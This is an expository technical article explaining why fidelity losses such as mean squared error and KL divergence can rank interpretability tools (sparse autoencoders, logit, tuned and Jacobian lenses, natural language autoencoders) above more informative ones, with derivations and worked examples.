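# Why fidelity losses can misrank interpretability tools by how informative they are

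## What interpretability tools produce and how their fidelity is scored

Interpretability is the study of what a neural network computes between its input and its output. Researchers often rank interpretability tools by a fidelity loss, which is an average error between what a tool produces and what the model contains or outputs. This can rank less informative tools above more informative ones. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) compared three tools that turn a model's internal state into a ranked list of words. The tool that best predicted the model's output at every depth recovered the fewest of the intermediate concepts the model had to work out.

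A fidelity loss misranks two tools when it places tool A above tool B even though a reader learns more from B. Understanding how this happens requires knowing what the tools produce and what each loss compares.

### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each token position it predicts the next token. It computes this prediction through a stack of layers. Each position has a vector called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and writes to. At the first layer, this vector encodes little more than the identity of the current token. At the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by a fixed matrix (the unembedding) to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. An activation is the vector a model holds at one layer and one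 token position.

Much of the interest in interpretability is in a model's middle layers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) revisits an example in which earlier researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. An internal feature associated with Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". Texas is an intermediate concept because it appears in neither the question nor the answer. Much of what people want interpretability tools to find is concepts like this, which nobody can see in the raw numbers.

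### A sum, a list of words, a text

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned directions. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, write it roughly like this:

x ≈ x̂ = x₀ + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here x is the activation, x̂ its reconstruction, x₀ a constant vector, dᵢ a learned direction, and fᵢ(x) the strength of that direction in this activation. There are far more directions than x has dimensions, but for any one activation nearly all the strengths are zero. Each direction with its strength is a latent. Training minimizes the squared distance between x and x̂ while limiting the number of active latents, either with a penalty or by keeping the k largest strengths and setting the rest to zero. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used the second method in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). Their largest SAE, for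 GPT-4 activations, had 16 million latents.

Training does not label the latents, so a person or a second language model looks at the passages where a latent is most active and writes a label for it. Šekrst and Geld point out that the training loss would be just as low if none of the directions were interpretable.

A lens turns an intermediate activation into a ranked list of vocabulary tokens. It skips the remaining layers and goes straight to the unembedding U:

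lens(h) = softmax( U · norm( A h ) )

where h is the activation, norm is the model's usual rescaling step and A is a matrix specific to the layer. The simplest variety, the logit lens, leaves h as it is. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found the logit lens unreliable on several models and introduced the tuned lens, which fits a map for each layer (a matrix plus a constant vector) so that the result matches the model's final prediction. The Jacobian lens of Gurnee and colleagues sets A to the average effect, over a thousand prompts, of a small change in h on the final layer at that position and at later ones. It may not suit every model: *J Lens a Failed Replication on GPT-2* reports that on that small, old model it came out far behind the logit lens.

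The newest of these tools, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), outputs prose. The design in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses two modified copies of the model under study. The verbalizer takes an activation in place of a token's embedding and writes a short text about it. The reconstructor, a copy cut off after the layer the activation came from, turns that text back into a vector without access to the activation. The two are trained together. The reconstructor learns by regression to match the original activation, and the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward the closer the reconstructed vector is to the original.

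Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that nothing in this objective requires the text to be readable, or even to be related in meaning to the activation. The text is readable because both halves are first trained on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote, and a penalty keeps the verbalizer from drifting far from that style.

### What each loss compares

For tools that rebuild the activation, which here means SAEs and NLAs, the plainest loss is the mean squared error (MSE):

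MSE = E ‖x − x̂‖²

The double bars stand for the length of a vector, and E is an average over activations that researchers collect by running the model on a body of text. For an NLA it is also an average over the texts the verbalizer might write, since the verbalizer samples its words at random. The size of an MSE depends on the size of the activations, which differs between layers and between models, so researchers usually convert it to the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

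FVE = 1 − E ‖x − x̂‖² / E ‖x − x̄‖²

Here x̄ is the mean activation, and the denominator is the error of an input-blind baseline, which outputs x̄ for every input. An FVE of 1 means perfect reconstruction, 0 means the tool does no better than the baseline, and a negative value means it does worse. If the baseline's error is 10 and the tool's error is 3, the FVE is 0.7, which is within the range of 0.6 to 0.8 that the NLAs of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reached.

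Definitions vary in small ways that can matter. O'Neill and colleagues put the variance of the error x − x̂ in the numerator, so a reconstruction that is off by the same vector every time doesn't get a worse score for it.

Lenses rebuild no activation. They produce a probability for every token, and so does the model, which makes it natural to compare the two distributions. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

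KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(v) · log( p(v) / q(v) )

with the sum running over all tokens v in the vocabulary. For a lens, p is the model's own next-token distribution and q is the lens's distribution at the same position. Researchers average the result over positions in a text and report a figure for each layer. The divergence is 0 when the two distributions agree exactly. Take a vocabulary of only two tokens, and suppose the model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 while the lens gives 0.5 to each: the divergence is about 0.37 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Order matters, since exchanging p and q gives 0.51.

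KL divergence can also score SAEs. It then compares two output distributions from the model itself, one from a normal run and one from a run in which the reconstruction x̂ replaces x at one layer and the later layers run on x̂.

The same substitution yields the spliced-in cross-entropy. Cross-entropy, the loss used to train language models, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over token positions. Spliced-in cross-entropy therefore compares the disturbed model with the text, whereas the KL divergence compares it with the undisturbed model. Even a perfect reconstruction leaves some cross-entropy, because the model does not predict text perfectly, so Gao and colleagues look at the difference from the undisturbed model. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) calls this difference the splice cost.

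A splice cost of, say, 0.2 nats is hard to judge by itself. Loss recovered puts it on a scale:

loss recovered = ( CE(zeros) − CE(x̂) ) / ( CE(zeros) − CE(x) )

CE(x) is the cross-entropy of the undisturbed model, CE(x̂) the cross-entropy with the reconstruction in place, and CE(zeros) the cross-entropy when a vector of zeros replaces the activation. According to *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), an SAE that always outputs zeros gets 0%, and a perfect one gets 100%. If the cross-entropy is 3.0 for the undisturbed model, 3.7 for the reconstruction and 10.0 for zeros, the tool recovers 90%. The protocol in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) runs the model three times over 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens held out from SAE training and averages over all non-padding positions.

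### Why researchers rely on these losses

Researchers use fidelity losses mainly because there are no ground-truth labels for the features inside a language model. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) explains that they therefore train SAEs on proxies such as sparsity and fidelity. A fidelity loss can be computed from only the model and some text. MSE takes so little compute that it can be calculated at every training step, and an SAE can train on it directly. The NLA verbalizer cannot, because no gradient passes through sampled words, but the negative of the error still works as a reward.

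A single number with known end points also lets people compare runs. Gao and colleagues fitted scaling laws relating MSE to the number of latents, the sparsity and the amount of compute used. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used FVE to compare the progress of three NLAs given different amounts of training.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that these comparisons have limits. They consider it unfair to compare MSE between SAEs with different numbers of latents, since a larger dictionary makes a low error easier to reach. In the extreme case they describe, an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent at a time could cover the whole space with latents and reconstruct every activation perfectly, but it would have no structure worth studying. Karvonen and colleagues regard the trade-off between sparsity and fidelity as necessary but not sufficient for judging an SAE, which seems about right. Researchers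 have kept relying on fidelity measures despite these warnings. In November 2026, Delisle and Tan still listed variance explained as one of the two main measures researchers use to evaluate SAEs.

### Informative, faithful and plausible

Researchers hope that a tool with a low loss is informative, meaning that a reader or a procedure can use its output to learn something new and true about the model's computation. Informativeness is easily confused with faithfulness and plausibility. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) calls an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausible if it convinces people. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. For example, a text generator trained on human-written explanations will produce reasons that people find convincing, but nothing guarantees that the model used those reasons.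 Fidelity sounds like faithfulness, but it is a distance between lists of numbers, and a small distance does not by itself make any statement about the model true.

An explanation can be faithful and still uninformative if it only tells readers what they already knew. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested two methods in which a second model answers questions about a target model's activations, such as what currency a country uses. On Llama 3.1 8B, the better method averaged 64% accuracy over six categories of question, the same as a copy of the model that saw only the input text. On Ministral 8B, the text-only copy averaged 68%, while the two methods averaged 61% and 27%. A correct answer on such a test may therefore reveal nothing about the target model beyond the text it had just read.

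An output can be informative even if part of it is false. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian and other languages. NLA texts mentioned the foreign language well before the model switched to it, which led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated replies. NLA texts also regularly confabulate details of the passage the model is reading. A reader who read them for themes and checked the rest still learned something true and new.

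According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers can assess faithfulness only through proxies, whose results can vary across tasks and models. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes testing whether an observer predicts the model's behaviour on related inputs better with the explanation than without it. This test arguably comes closer to measuring informativeness, because a true explanation that repeated what the observer could already see would not improve the predictions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call NLA texts more informative when the texts let a grader recover more facts that the experimenters already know. They concede that a language model with the full input would probably do well on the same tasks, so they are using "informative" in a weaker sense.

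### Three separate faults

A fidelity loss can misrank tools because it rewards averages. When a tool cannot distinguish between two possible activations, outputting their midpoint gives a lower expected squared error than outputting either one, even though the model may never produce an activation near it.

Another fault is that squared error weights each direction in activation space by how much the activations vary along it, regardless of how the model uses that direction. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance but missed a third of the variance outside a single dominant direction.

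The last fault is that the loss doesn't test individual claims. It scores each output as a whole, so a false sentence in an NLA text doesn't raise the loss if the reconstructor doesn't need that sentence. In the texts that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied, the share of false claims stayed roughly flat during training while FVE rose.

These faults can occur together, but fixing one may not fix the others. For example, rescaling the directions so that each counts equally would fix the weighting, but the midpoint would still score better under the rescaled error than committing to one value, and a false sentence would still go unchecked.

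## Why an averaged output minimises the loss

Interpretability tools nearly always work from incomplete information about the target. An SAE uses only a few active latents, an NLA's reconstructor uses only a short text, and a lens uses only an intermediate activation. This information, y, usually leaves several values of the target possible, but the tool must still produce a single output.

### The mean under squared error

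Call the target x and the output s. Let m = E[x | y] be the conditional mean, the average of all the values x could take given y. Adding and subtracting m inside the squared error gives

‖x − s‖² = ‖x − m‖² + 2 (x − m)·(m − s) + ‖m − s‖²

Now average over the values x could take. The vector m − s is the same for all of them, and x − m averages to zero by the definition of m, so the middle term disappears:

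E[ ‖x − s‖² | y ] = E[ ‖x − m‖² | y ] + ‖m − s‖²

The first term is the spread of x around its mean, which does not depend on s. The second is zero when s = m and positive otherwise. So the conditional mean has the lowest expected squared error, and any other output increases the error by its squared distance from the mean.

In this argument, m need not be a value that x can take. Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, give an example in which x is −1, 0 or 1 and the estimator receives x plus random noise. The best estimate under squared error can be anywhere between −1 and 1, so it hardly ever equals one of the three possible values. Bishop (1994), in *Mixture density networks*, warned that averaging several correct answers may not give a correct answer, and proposed networks that output a probability distribution instead of one value.

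An output that is close to its target may still not help whatever uses it next. Du and Ma (2026), in *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion*, study text generators that produce vectors and then decode them into words. They point out that a vector can be close to its target in MSE and still lie outside the region that decodes correctly.

The mean can also discard information that the tool had. Suppose x is 0 half the time and otherwise +1 or −1 with equal odds, and y shows whether x is 0 but not its sign. The conditional mean is 0 in both cases, so a tool that minimizes MSE always outputs 0, and a reader can't tell from the output whether x is 0.

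### The mixture under KL divergence

When the target is itself a probability distribution, as it is for a lens, the same thing happens to whole distributions. Suppose y leaves several target distributions p₁, p₂, … possible, with probabilities w₁, w₂, …, and the tool outputs q. Let p̄ = Σ wᵢ pᵢ be their weighted average, or mixture. For each token, log(pᵢ/q) = log(pᵢ/p̄) + log(p̄/q). The last logarithm is the same for every i, so averaging over i turns the pᵢ in front of it into p̄, and the expected divergence splits in two:

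Σ wᵢ KL(pᵢ ‖ q) = Σ wᵢ KL(pᵢ ‖ p̄) + KL(p̄ ‖ q)

Again, only the second term depends on the output q, and it is zero when q = p̄. Cross-entropy has the same minimiser because it differs from KL divergence only by the entropy of the target, which does not depend on q.

Suppose a model answers a question about a state capital. In half the cases it gives "Austin" a probability of 0.98 and "Sacramento" 0.02, and in the other half the reverse. A tool that can't distinguish the cases has an expected divergence of 0.60 nats if it gives each city 0.5, compared with 1.87 nats if it always outputs one of the model's two distributions. The model never gives the cities equal probability, but someone who sees the tool's even split can't tell whether it reflects uncertainty in the model or the tool's failure to distinguish the cases.

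Squared error and KL divergence behave alike because both are Bregman divergences. A Bregman divergence starts from a strictly convex function F and measures how far F at the target lies above the tangent to F at the output:

D(x ‖ s) = F(x) − F(s) − ∇F(s)·(x − s)

The Bregman divergence defined by F is squared error when F is the squared length, and KL divergence when F is negative entropy. Pfau (2025), in *A Generalized Bias-Variance Decomposition for Bregman Divergences*, gives a short proof that the mean minimizes the expected value of any Bregman divergence. The gradient with respect to s is ∇²F(s)(s − E[x]), which is zero only at s = E[x]. If the output and target are exchanged, the minimizer is a different kind of average. For KL divergence, it is the geometric mean of the distributions, rescaled to sum to one.

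Delong and Wüthrich (2026) state in *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination* that the converse also holds under mild conditions, so Bregman divergences are the only losses that the mean always minimizes. Replacing one Bregman divergence with another therefore still favors an averaged output. Other losses have their own distortions. The 0–1 loss, which penalizes every wrong answer equally, is lowest for the single most probable value. When Blau and Michaeli used it to denoise pictures of digits, some of which were blank, the share of blank outputs grew as the noise increased.

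### A target that is +1 or −1

In the simplest case where averaging leads to misranking, the target is a single number that is +1 or −1 with equal odds. One tool always outputs 0, so it carries no information about the sign. Its squared error is always 1, so its MSE is 1 and its FVE is 0.

Another tool outputs +1 or −1 and is right 70% of the time, whichever the true sign is. Its squared error is 0 when it is right and 4 when it is wrong, so its MSE is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 and its FVE is −0.2. The true sign has one bit of uncertainty before we see the output and −0.7 log₂ 0.7 − 0.3 log₂ 0.3 ≈ 0.88 bits afterwards, so the output carries about 0.12 bits of information about the sign. The constant carries none, yet it has the lower MSE. A tool that is right with probability a has an MSE of 4(1 − a), so it has to be right 75% of the time to match the constant's MSE.

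A simple rescaling brings the second tool's MSE below the constant's. When the tool outputs +1, the average value of the target is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Multiplying all its outputs by 0.4 gives an MSE of 0.7 × 0.6² + 0.3 × 1.4² = 0.84, compared with 1 for the constant. The reader loses nothing, since the sign of ±0.4 is as easy to read as the sign of ±1. In general, the best multiplier is 2a − 1, which reduces the MSE to 1 − (2a − 1)².

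| Tool | MSE | FVE | Bits about the sign | MSE after the best rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always outputs 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Right 60% of the time | 1.60 | −0.60 | 0.03 | 0.96 |
| Right 70% of the time | 1.20 | −0.20 | 0.12 | 0.84 |
| Right 75% of the time | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Right 90% of the time | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| Always wrong | 4.00 | −3.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

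The tool that is always wrong has the worst MSE in the table, but anyone who knows to reverse its output learns the sign every time. After rescaling, the MSE ranks all six tools by how informative they are.

### Raw outputs and the best decoder

The reply works because it changes what gets the score. MSE on the raw output measures how close s is to x. MSE after rescaling measures how close anyone could get to x by starting from s, at least with a multiplier. Allowing any function g in place of the multiplier gives

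lowest achievable loss = min over g of E[ L(x, g(s)) ]

where L is the loss and g is the decoder. For squared error the best decoder returns c = E[x | s], the average target among all the cases in which the tool gives the output s. The raw MSE then splits into three parts:

MSE = E‖x − x̄‖² + E‖s − c‖² − E‖c − x̄‖²

The first part is the error of always outputting the mean. The second is miscalibration, the distance between the raw output and its best correction. The third is discrimination, the distance between the corrected output and a constant. Delong and Wüthrich prove a version of this split for single numbers that holds for every Bregman divergence. For the tool that is right 70% of the time, the MSE is 1 + 0.36 − 0.16 = 1.2. Its FVE of −0.2 is the 0.16 of discrimination minus the 0.36 of miscalibration, so a reader who sees only the −0.2 can't tell an overconfident tool from an uninformative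 one. This problem doesn't arise when comparing two tools without miscalibration, because the one with more discrimination has the lower MSE.

*Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) proves the corresponding result for probabilities, using cross-entropy and similar losses. Part of the loss is what the best post-processing would remove, and the rest depends on how well the outputs separate the cases. The difference in cross-entropy between the best constant and the best decoder, measured in bits, is always the amount of information the output carries about the target. Suppose the tool that is right 70% of the time gives its chosen sign a probability of 0.99. Its cross-entropy is 1.39 nats, twice the 0.69 of a tool that always gives each sign 0.5. If it lowers its stated probability to 0.7, its cross-entropy falls to 0.61 nats, which is 0.08 nats below the constant,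 or the same 0.12 bits as before.

If a tool is scored by the loss of the best decoder for its output, extra information cannot make the score worse. Suppose a tool outputs a, and a new version outputs both a and b. Every decoder for a also works on the pair, by ignoring b, so the lowest achievable loss for the pair is at most the lowest for a. A raw score can get worse, because an SAE or a text can raise its MSE by adding a true but badly scaled detail.

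This doesn't settle comparisons where neither tool's output can be worked out from the other's. The order may then depend on the loss, and Delong and Wüthrich find that in practice one predictor very rarely beats another under all Bregman divergences. The tool that gives more bits can also have the higher squared error if its bits concern directions with little variance.

The difference between the two scores is large enough to matter in practice, at least for ordinary classifiers. Berta and colleagues tracked both parts of the cross-entropy while a network learned to recognize small images. The parts reached their lowest points at different times, so the version with the lowest raw loss was best on neither. They then chose the version by its loss after temperature scaling, which multiplies all the log-probabilities by one fitted number. On three image datasets, this gave a lower final loss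 than choosing by raw loss, even when both chosen versions were temperature-scaled at the end. The results were less clear on small or easy tabular datasets.

### When refitting is possible

Refitting needs numerical outputs, known targets for held-out data, and a decoder simple enough to fit reliably. SAE reconstructions meet these conditions, so a researcher can fit a single scale factor, or one per latent, on some activations and measure the MSE on others. For a lens, the researcher can fit a temperature. Changing the temperature doesn't change how the tokens are ranked, so two lenses can produce the same ranked list and still get very different KL divergences. An NLA already includes a fitted decoder, because its reconstructor learns what each text implies about the activation. Comparing NLAs by MSE therefore comes closer to scoring the best decoder than comparing raw vectors does.

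Refitting is harder when a person reads the output. If a latent is labelled "Texas", no dataset records what the reader should conclude from it, and no one can rescale the reader's interpretation. A language model can replace the reader as the decoder, but it may add facts that the tool didn't supply. Flexible decoders can also overfit. Berta and colleagues warn that minimising over all possible functions on a finite sample would overfit drastically, so the estimate depends on how flexible a decoder the researcher allows.

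A very good decoder can make the score useless. Suppose a tool outputs the activation with its coordinates scrambled. Its raw MSE is very high, and a fitted matrix brings the error to zero, but the reader has learned nothing. Choosing a class of decoders therefore means assuming how much work a reader can do. A single scale factor is probably safe, but a deep network probably isn't. No decoder can recover information that the tool has averaged away. In the earlier case, the output was 0 whether or not x was 0, so no decoder could use it to distinguish the two possibilities.

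Refitting does not remove every misranking. Schneider and Vlachos (2020), in *Explaining Neural Networks by Decoding Layer Activations*, trained decoders to rebuild pictures of clothing from the layers of a small image classifier. They also trained an ordinary autoencoder with the same architecture only to rebuild the pictures. At the last layer, which holds ten numbers, the pictures decoded from the classifier had a reconstruction loss of 28.6, against 8.48 for the autoencoder's. Yet new classifiers reached 89% accuracy when trained on the classifier's pictures and 83% when trained on the autoencoder's. Both decoders were already fitted, so miscalibration is an unlikely explanation. Some advantage is unsurprising, because the original classifier had learned from the class labels. The autoencoder also had to use its ten numbers for whatever varies most between pictures, including grey tones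 that the classifier ignored. The classifier's pictures were also blurrier, so blur alone is a poor sign that an output is uninformative.

### Blurred and sharp images

Researchers who restore damaged or low-resolution images encountered the averaging problem well before interpretability researchers did. Many sharp originals could have produced the same degraded image, and their average is a blur. *Learning to Generate Images With Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2015) compared networks trained to minimize MSE with otherwise identical networks trained on structural similarity (SSIM), a score that compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small patches. Twenty people each saw 100 originals alongside both reconstructions and preferred the SSIM version for 86.25% of the images. Another test used larger images and added a network trained on absolute error. The network trained on a multi-scale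 form of SSIM came first in 709 of 1,000 rankings. Where the preference was strongest, the MSE versions had lost important details of the objects.

This is good evidence that people dislike what MSE produces, but it isn't evidence against fidelity losses in general, because SSIM also compares a reconstruction with its original. The results of *Photo-Realistic Single Image Super-Resolution Using a Generative Adversarial Network* (2016) are harder to reconcile with fidelity measures. Its 26 raters scored enlarged images on a scale from 1 to 5. Some of the images came from SRGAN, a network trained partly to make its outputs hard to tell from real photographs. Blau and Michaeli report that the raters scored SRGAN's images very highly, and that none of the fidelity measures Blau and Michaeli tried, including SSIM, were consistent with those ratings.

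Blau and Michaeli's explanation is that fidelity and realism conflict. They define distortion as the average error between the original X and the restored image X̂, by any measure of error. They define perceptual quality as the distance between the distribution of restored images and the distribution of natural ones, which doesn't depend on matching a particular original. The distance is zero when even a perfect judge could do no better than chance at telling restored images from real ones. They prove that the smallest achievable distance stays the same or grows as the permitted distortion shrinks, for every measure of distortion and not just MSE.

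For squared error they also bound the price of realism. Suppose the algorithm picks one image at random from the possible originals, with the right probabilities. The original and the pick are then two independent draws from the same distribution around the conditional mean m, so their expected squared distance is the sum of two equal spreads:

E‖X − X̂‖² = E‖X − m‖² + E‖X̂ − m‖² = 2 E‖X − m‖²

The restored images are perfectly realistic and their MSE is exactly twice the minimum, so perfect realism never requires more than doubling the minimum MSE. When Blau and Michaeli compared 16 algorithms for enlarging photographs fourfold, the most realistic ones came close to this factor of two. Among the best algorithms, greater realism came with more distortion, though weaker algorithms could improve on both at once. A fidelity loss may therefore be a reasonable guide while interpretability tools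 are crude, and become misleading only once they improve.

Often realism costs less than double. Freirich, Michaeli and Meir (2021), in *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space*, derived the exact curve for squared error:

D(P) = D* + ( max(P* − P, 0) )²

Here D* is the minimum MSE, P is the permitted Wasserstein-2 distance between the distributions of outputs and real images (roughly how far one distribution has to move to become the other), and P* is that distance for the conditional mean. *Flow Map Denoisers* (2026) uses the same formula. Random picking achieves full realism with the lowest possible MSE only when each part of the image is either fully recoverable or completely lost, which Freirich and colleagues consider unlikely in most practical cases.

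The formula also applies to the +1 or −1 target. With a signal that is right 70% of the time, the conditional mean is ±0.4 and D* is 0.84. Full realism requires moving ±0.4 out to ±1, a distance of 0.6, which adds 0.6² = 0.36 and gives an MSE of 1.2. This is the MSE of the tool that reports the signal at full strength, and that tool carries 0.12 bits, the same as ±0.4. Picking a sign at random with odds of 70 to 30 in favour of the signal gives an MSE of 1.68, and since the result is right only 58% of the time, it carries about 0.02 bits. So an output can become sharper without becoming more informative, and choosing the sign at random loses information. Freirich and colleagues prove part of this in general, showing that an algorithm can reach any point on the curve by transforming the blurred conditional mean, without using the degraded image again.

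Interpretability researchers should be wary, then, of concluding that specific outputs are better than averaged ones. *Looks Too Good To Be True* (Cohen, Kligvasser et al., 2024) found that as restored images became more realistic, they also contained more hallucinations, meaning convincing details that the originals lacked. The paper also proves that meeting a stricter standard of realism, under which the outputs must have the right distribution for each degraded image separately, at least doubles the uncertainty about the error. An averaged output has the advantage of not inventing details. A tool whose specific claims are right 70% of the time is worth more than a constant output only if readers know to treat those claims as 70% reliable.

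### Input-blind baselines

The simplest check for averaging is to compare a tool with an output that doesn't depend on the input. Weather forecasters have long done this. The guide *Forecast verification* defines a forecast's skill as its accuracy relative to a reference, usually an unskilled one such as random chance. FVE is a skill score with the mean activation as its reference.

The best constant to compare a tool against depends on the loss. For KL divergence, it is the average of the model's output distributions over the text, as the mixture argument above shows. This comparison is especially important for a tool that can produce that average by itself, as the tuned lens can through its fitted constant vector. Loss recovered also uses a constant baseline, zeros, but this is not necessarily the best constant, and a weak baseline makes every tool look better.

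A tool that only matches the baseline may still carry information. For example, the tool that is right 75% of the time has the same MSE as the constant. Fitting a scale factor distinguishes the two, and so does shuffling. If a researcher pairs each output with a randomly chosen target, the constant's MSE stays at 1, while the other tool's MSE rises from 1 to 2, which shows that its outputs were related to their inputs.

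A tool can also beat the baseline without being informative. For example, a tool that outputs the mean activation for the current token may have a respectable FVE, especially in early layers, where the activation encodes little else, but the reader can already see the token. A fairer baseline would use all the information the reader already has. For a tool that describes activations in words, that is the whole input text. Li and colleagues made this text-only comparison, and their activation-reading methods failed to beat it.

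## KL divergence and the lenses that read a model's intermediate layers

KL divergence measures how far a lens's output is from the model's final next-token distribution, which anyone can get by running the model. But people use a lens to find out what the model computes before that output. A lens with zero KL at every layer would just repeat the model's answer, and people would learn little from it beyond how early the answer can be decoded.

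### Three ways to decode an activation

*interpreting GPT*, a 2020 blog post by the pseudonymous nostalgebraist, introduced the logit lens and reported that GPT-2's intermediate activations often make sense when decoded as though they were final. Each later layer adds an update to the residual stream, so the final activation is the intermediate activation h plus the sum of the remaining updates. The logit lens sets that sum to zero.

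The logit lens works when the layers share the same coordinates. Nostalgebraist suggested that they might because each layer adds to its input instead of replacing it, and because the usual training penalty on large weights favours many small changes over a few big ones. Nostalgebraist's post already used KL divergence from the final output to show the readouts getting closer to that output with depth.

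On other models the zero is a poor guess. For BLOOM and OPT 125M, Belrose and colleagues found that the logit lens's top token was often just the input token in more than half the layers. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* they replaced the zero with something learned:

tuned lens(h) = softmax( U · norm( A h + b ) )

The constant b represents the average of the missing updates, and the matrix A corrects for the change of coordinates between layers. Training starts from A = I and minimizes the average KL divergence of the lens's distribution from the model's final distribution, so the fidelity loss is also this lens's training objective.

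The Jacobian lens isn't fitted to the model's predictions. For its matrix, Gurnee and colleagues average the derivatives (the Jacobian) of the final activation with respect to the activation at position t:

J = E[ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_t ], with t′ ≥ t

J replaces A, with no constant added, so setting J = I gives the logit lens. Row v of UJ is the lens vector for token v, a direction in the residual stream that on average makes the model more likely to produce v, now or later.

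The tuned and Jacobian lenses both replace the remaining layers with a linear map, but the tuned lens is fitted to predict the model's output, while the Jacobian lens uses derivatives. Suppose one coordinate of the final activation is z = αh + βu, where h is a coordinate of the activation we are reading, u is information held at an earlier position, and the two are correlated, with u = γh + noise. The best linear prediction of z from h has slope α + βγ, while the derivative of z with respect to h is α. With α = 0.2, β = 1 and γ = 0.7, the slopes are 0.9 and 0.2. A predictor does better by using whatever tends to accompany h, including information the model has yet to compute from other positions. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic commissioned from an outside researcher, explains the tuned lens's weakness in much the same way.

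The contrast is less sharp than it sounds. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) points out that the average derivative and the least-squares fit coincide when the inputs are Gaussian. They differ in the example above only because z also depends on u. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) note in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that real activations are far from Gaussian, since a few values can be orders of magnitude larger than the rest.

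Ostrow and colleagues also show that the Jacobian lens has its own averaging problem, because an average of many Jacobians need not behave like any one of them. Averaging preserves the directions whose effect on the output is large, steady over later positions and similar across contexts. If the model uses a concept differently in every context, the concept's effects can cancel out, and the lens may miss it.

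### Red and Mars

Suppose a prompt describes a planet without naming it and asks for its colour. The model has to work out that the planet is Mars before it can answer "red". Its output gives red 0.90, Mars 0.01 and everything else 0.09, which we can treat as a single entry. Here are four readouts that a lens might give at a middle layer:

| Readout | red | Mars | other | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
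| Half-formed answer | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| Answer first, Mars second | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| Same output for every prompt | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.79 | 1.16 |
| Mars first | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 1.92 |

Only two of these readouts contain information about Mars, and both score worse on KL divergence than the half-formed answer. The one that ranks Mars first also scores worse than a readout that ignores the input.

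KL divergence weights each token by the probability the model gives it. Raising Mars from 0.01 to 0.80 lowers the divergence by 0.01 × ln 80, or about 0.04 nats, while lowering red from 0.90 to 0.10 raises it by 0.9 × ln 9, or about 1.98 nats.

Fitting a temperature doesn't fix the last readout. "Mars" ranks above "red" at every temperature, so the best setting flattens the three entries to a third each. That lowers the KL to 0.74, but the readout no longer favors any entry. A decoder that was also given the question could turn "Mars" into "red", but it could probably have answered the question without the lens.

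This problem is separate from averaging. Even a lens with perfect information about the output would rank Mars near the bottom of its list, because the loss trains the lens to match the output, which is the wrong target for a reader who wants the intermediate concept.

### Six sets of known intermediates

Gurnee and colleagues show readouts from Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a prompt where the intermediate step is Mars and the answer is red. They number the layers from 0 to 100 by depth. The Jacobian lens gives "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens shows Mars and red in the upper layers but gives fragments such as "vah" below layer 58. The tuned lens ranks "red" first from layer 38 onwards, with "Mars" lower in the list in some layers. On a rhyming couplet, the Jacobian lens shows the rhyme the model is planning, while the tuned lens gives whitespace because the next token is a line break.

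To measure this, they assembled six sets of prompts: multihop, association, multilingual, order-of-operations, poetry and typo. Each prompt has at least one known intermediate concept, always a single-token word. They read each lens at one chosen position per prompt. An intermediate counts as recovered at k if it is among the lens's top k tokens at any layer, and pass@k is the fraction recovered. The final score is the area under the curve of pass@k against log k, scaled so that a lens that always ranks the intermediate first scores 1. Because of the logarithm, moving a concept from rank 100 to rank 10 counts as much as moving it from 10 to 1.

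The Jacobian lens came first on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on multihop and association and substantial on the other four. The tuned lens came last overall and recovered almost nothing on association and poetry. In those two sets, the readout position is a full stop or a line break, where the next token has little to do with the concept.

Pass@k counts how often a lens lists the right word but doesn't penalize it for listing wrong ones. A lens whose list changes from layer to layer has more chances to include the right word than one that repeats the same answer at every layer. This could explain part of the tuned lens's deficit.

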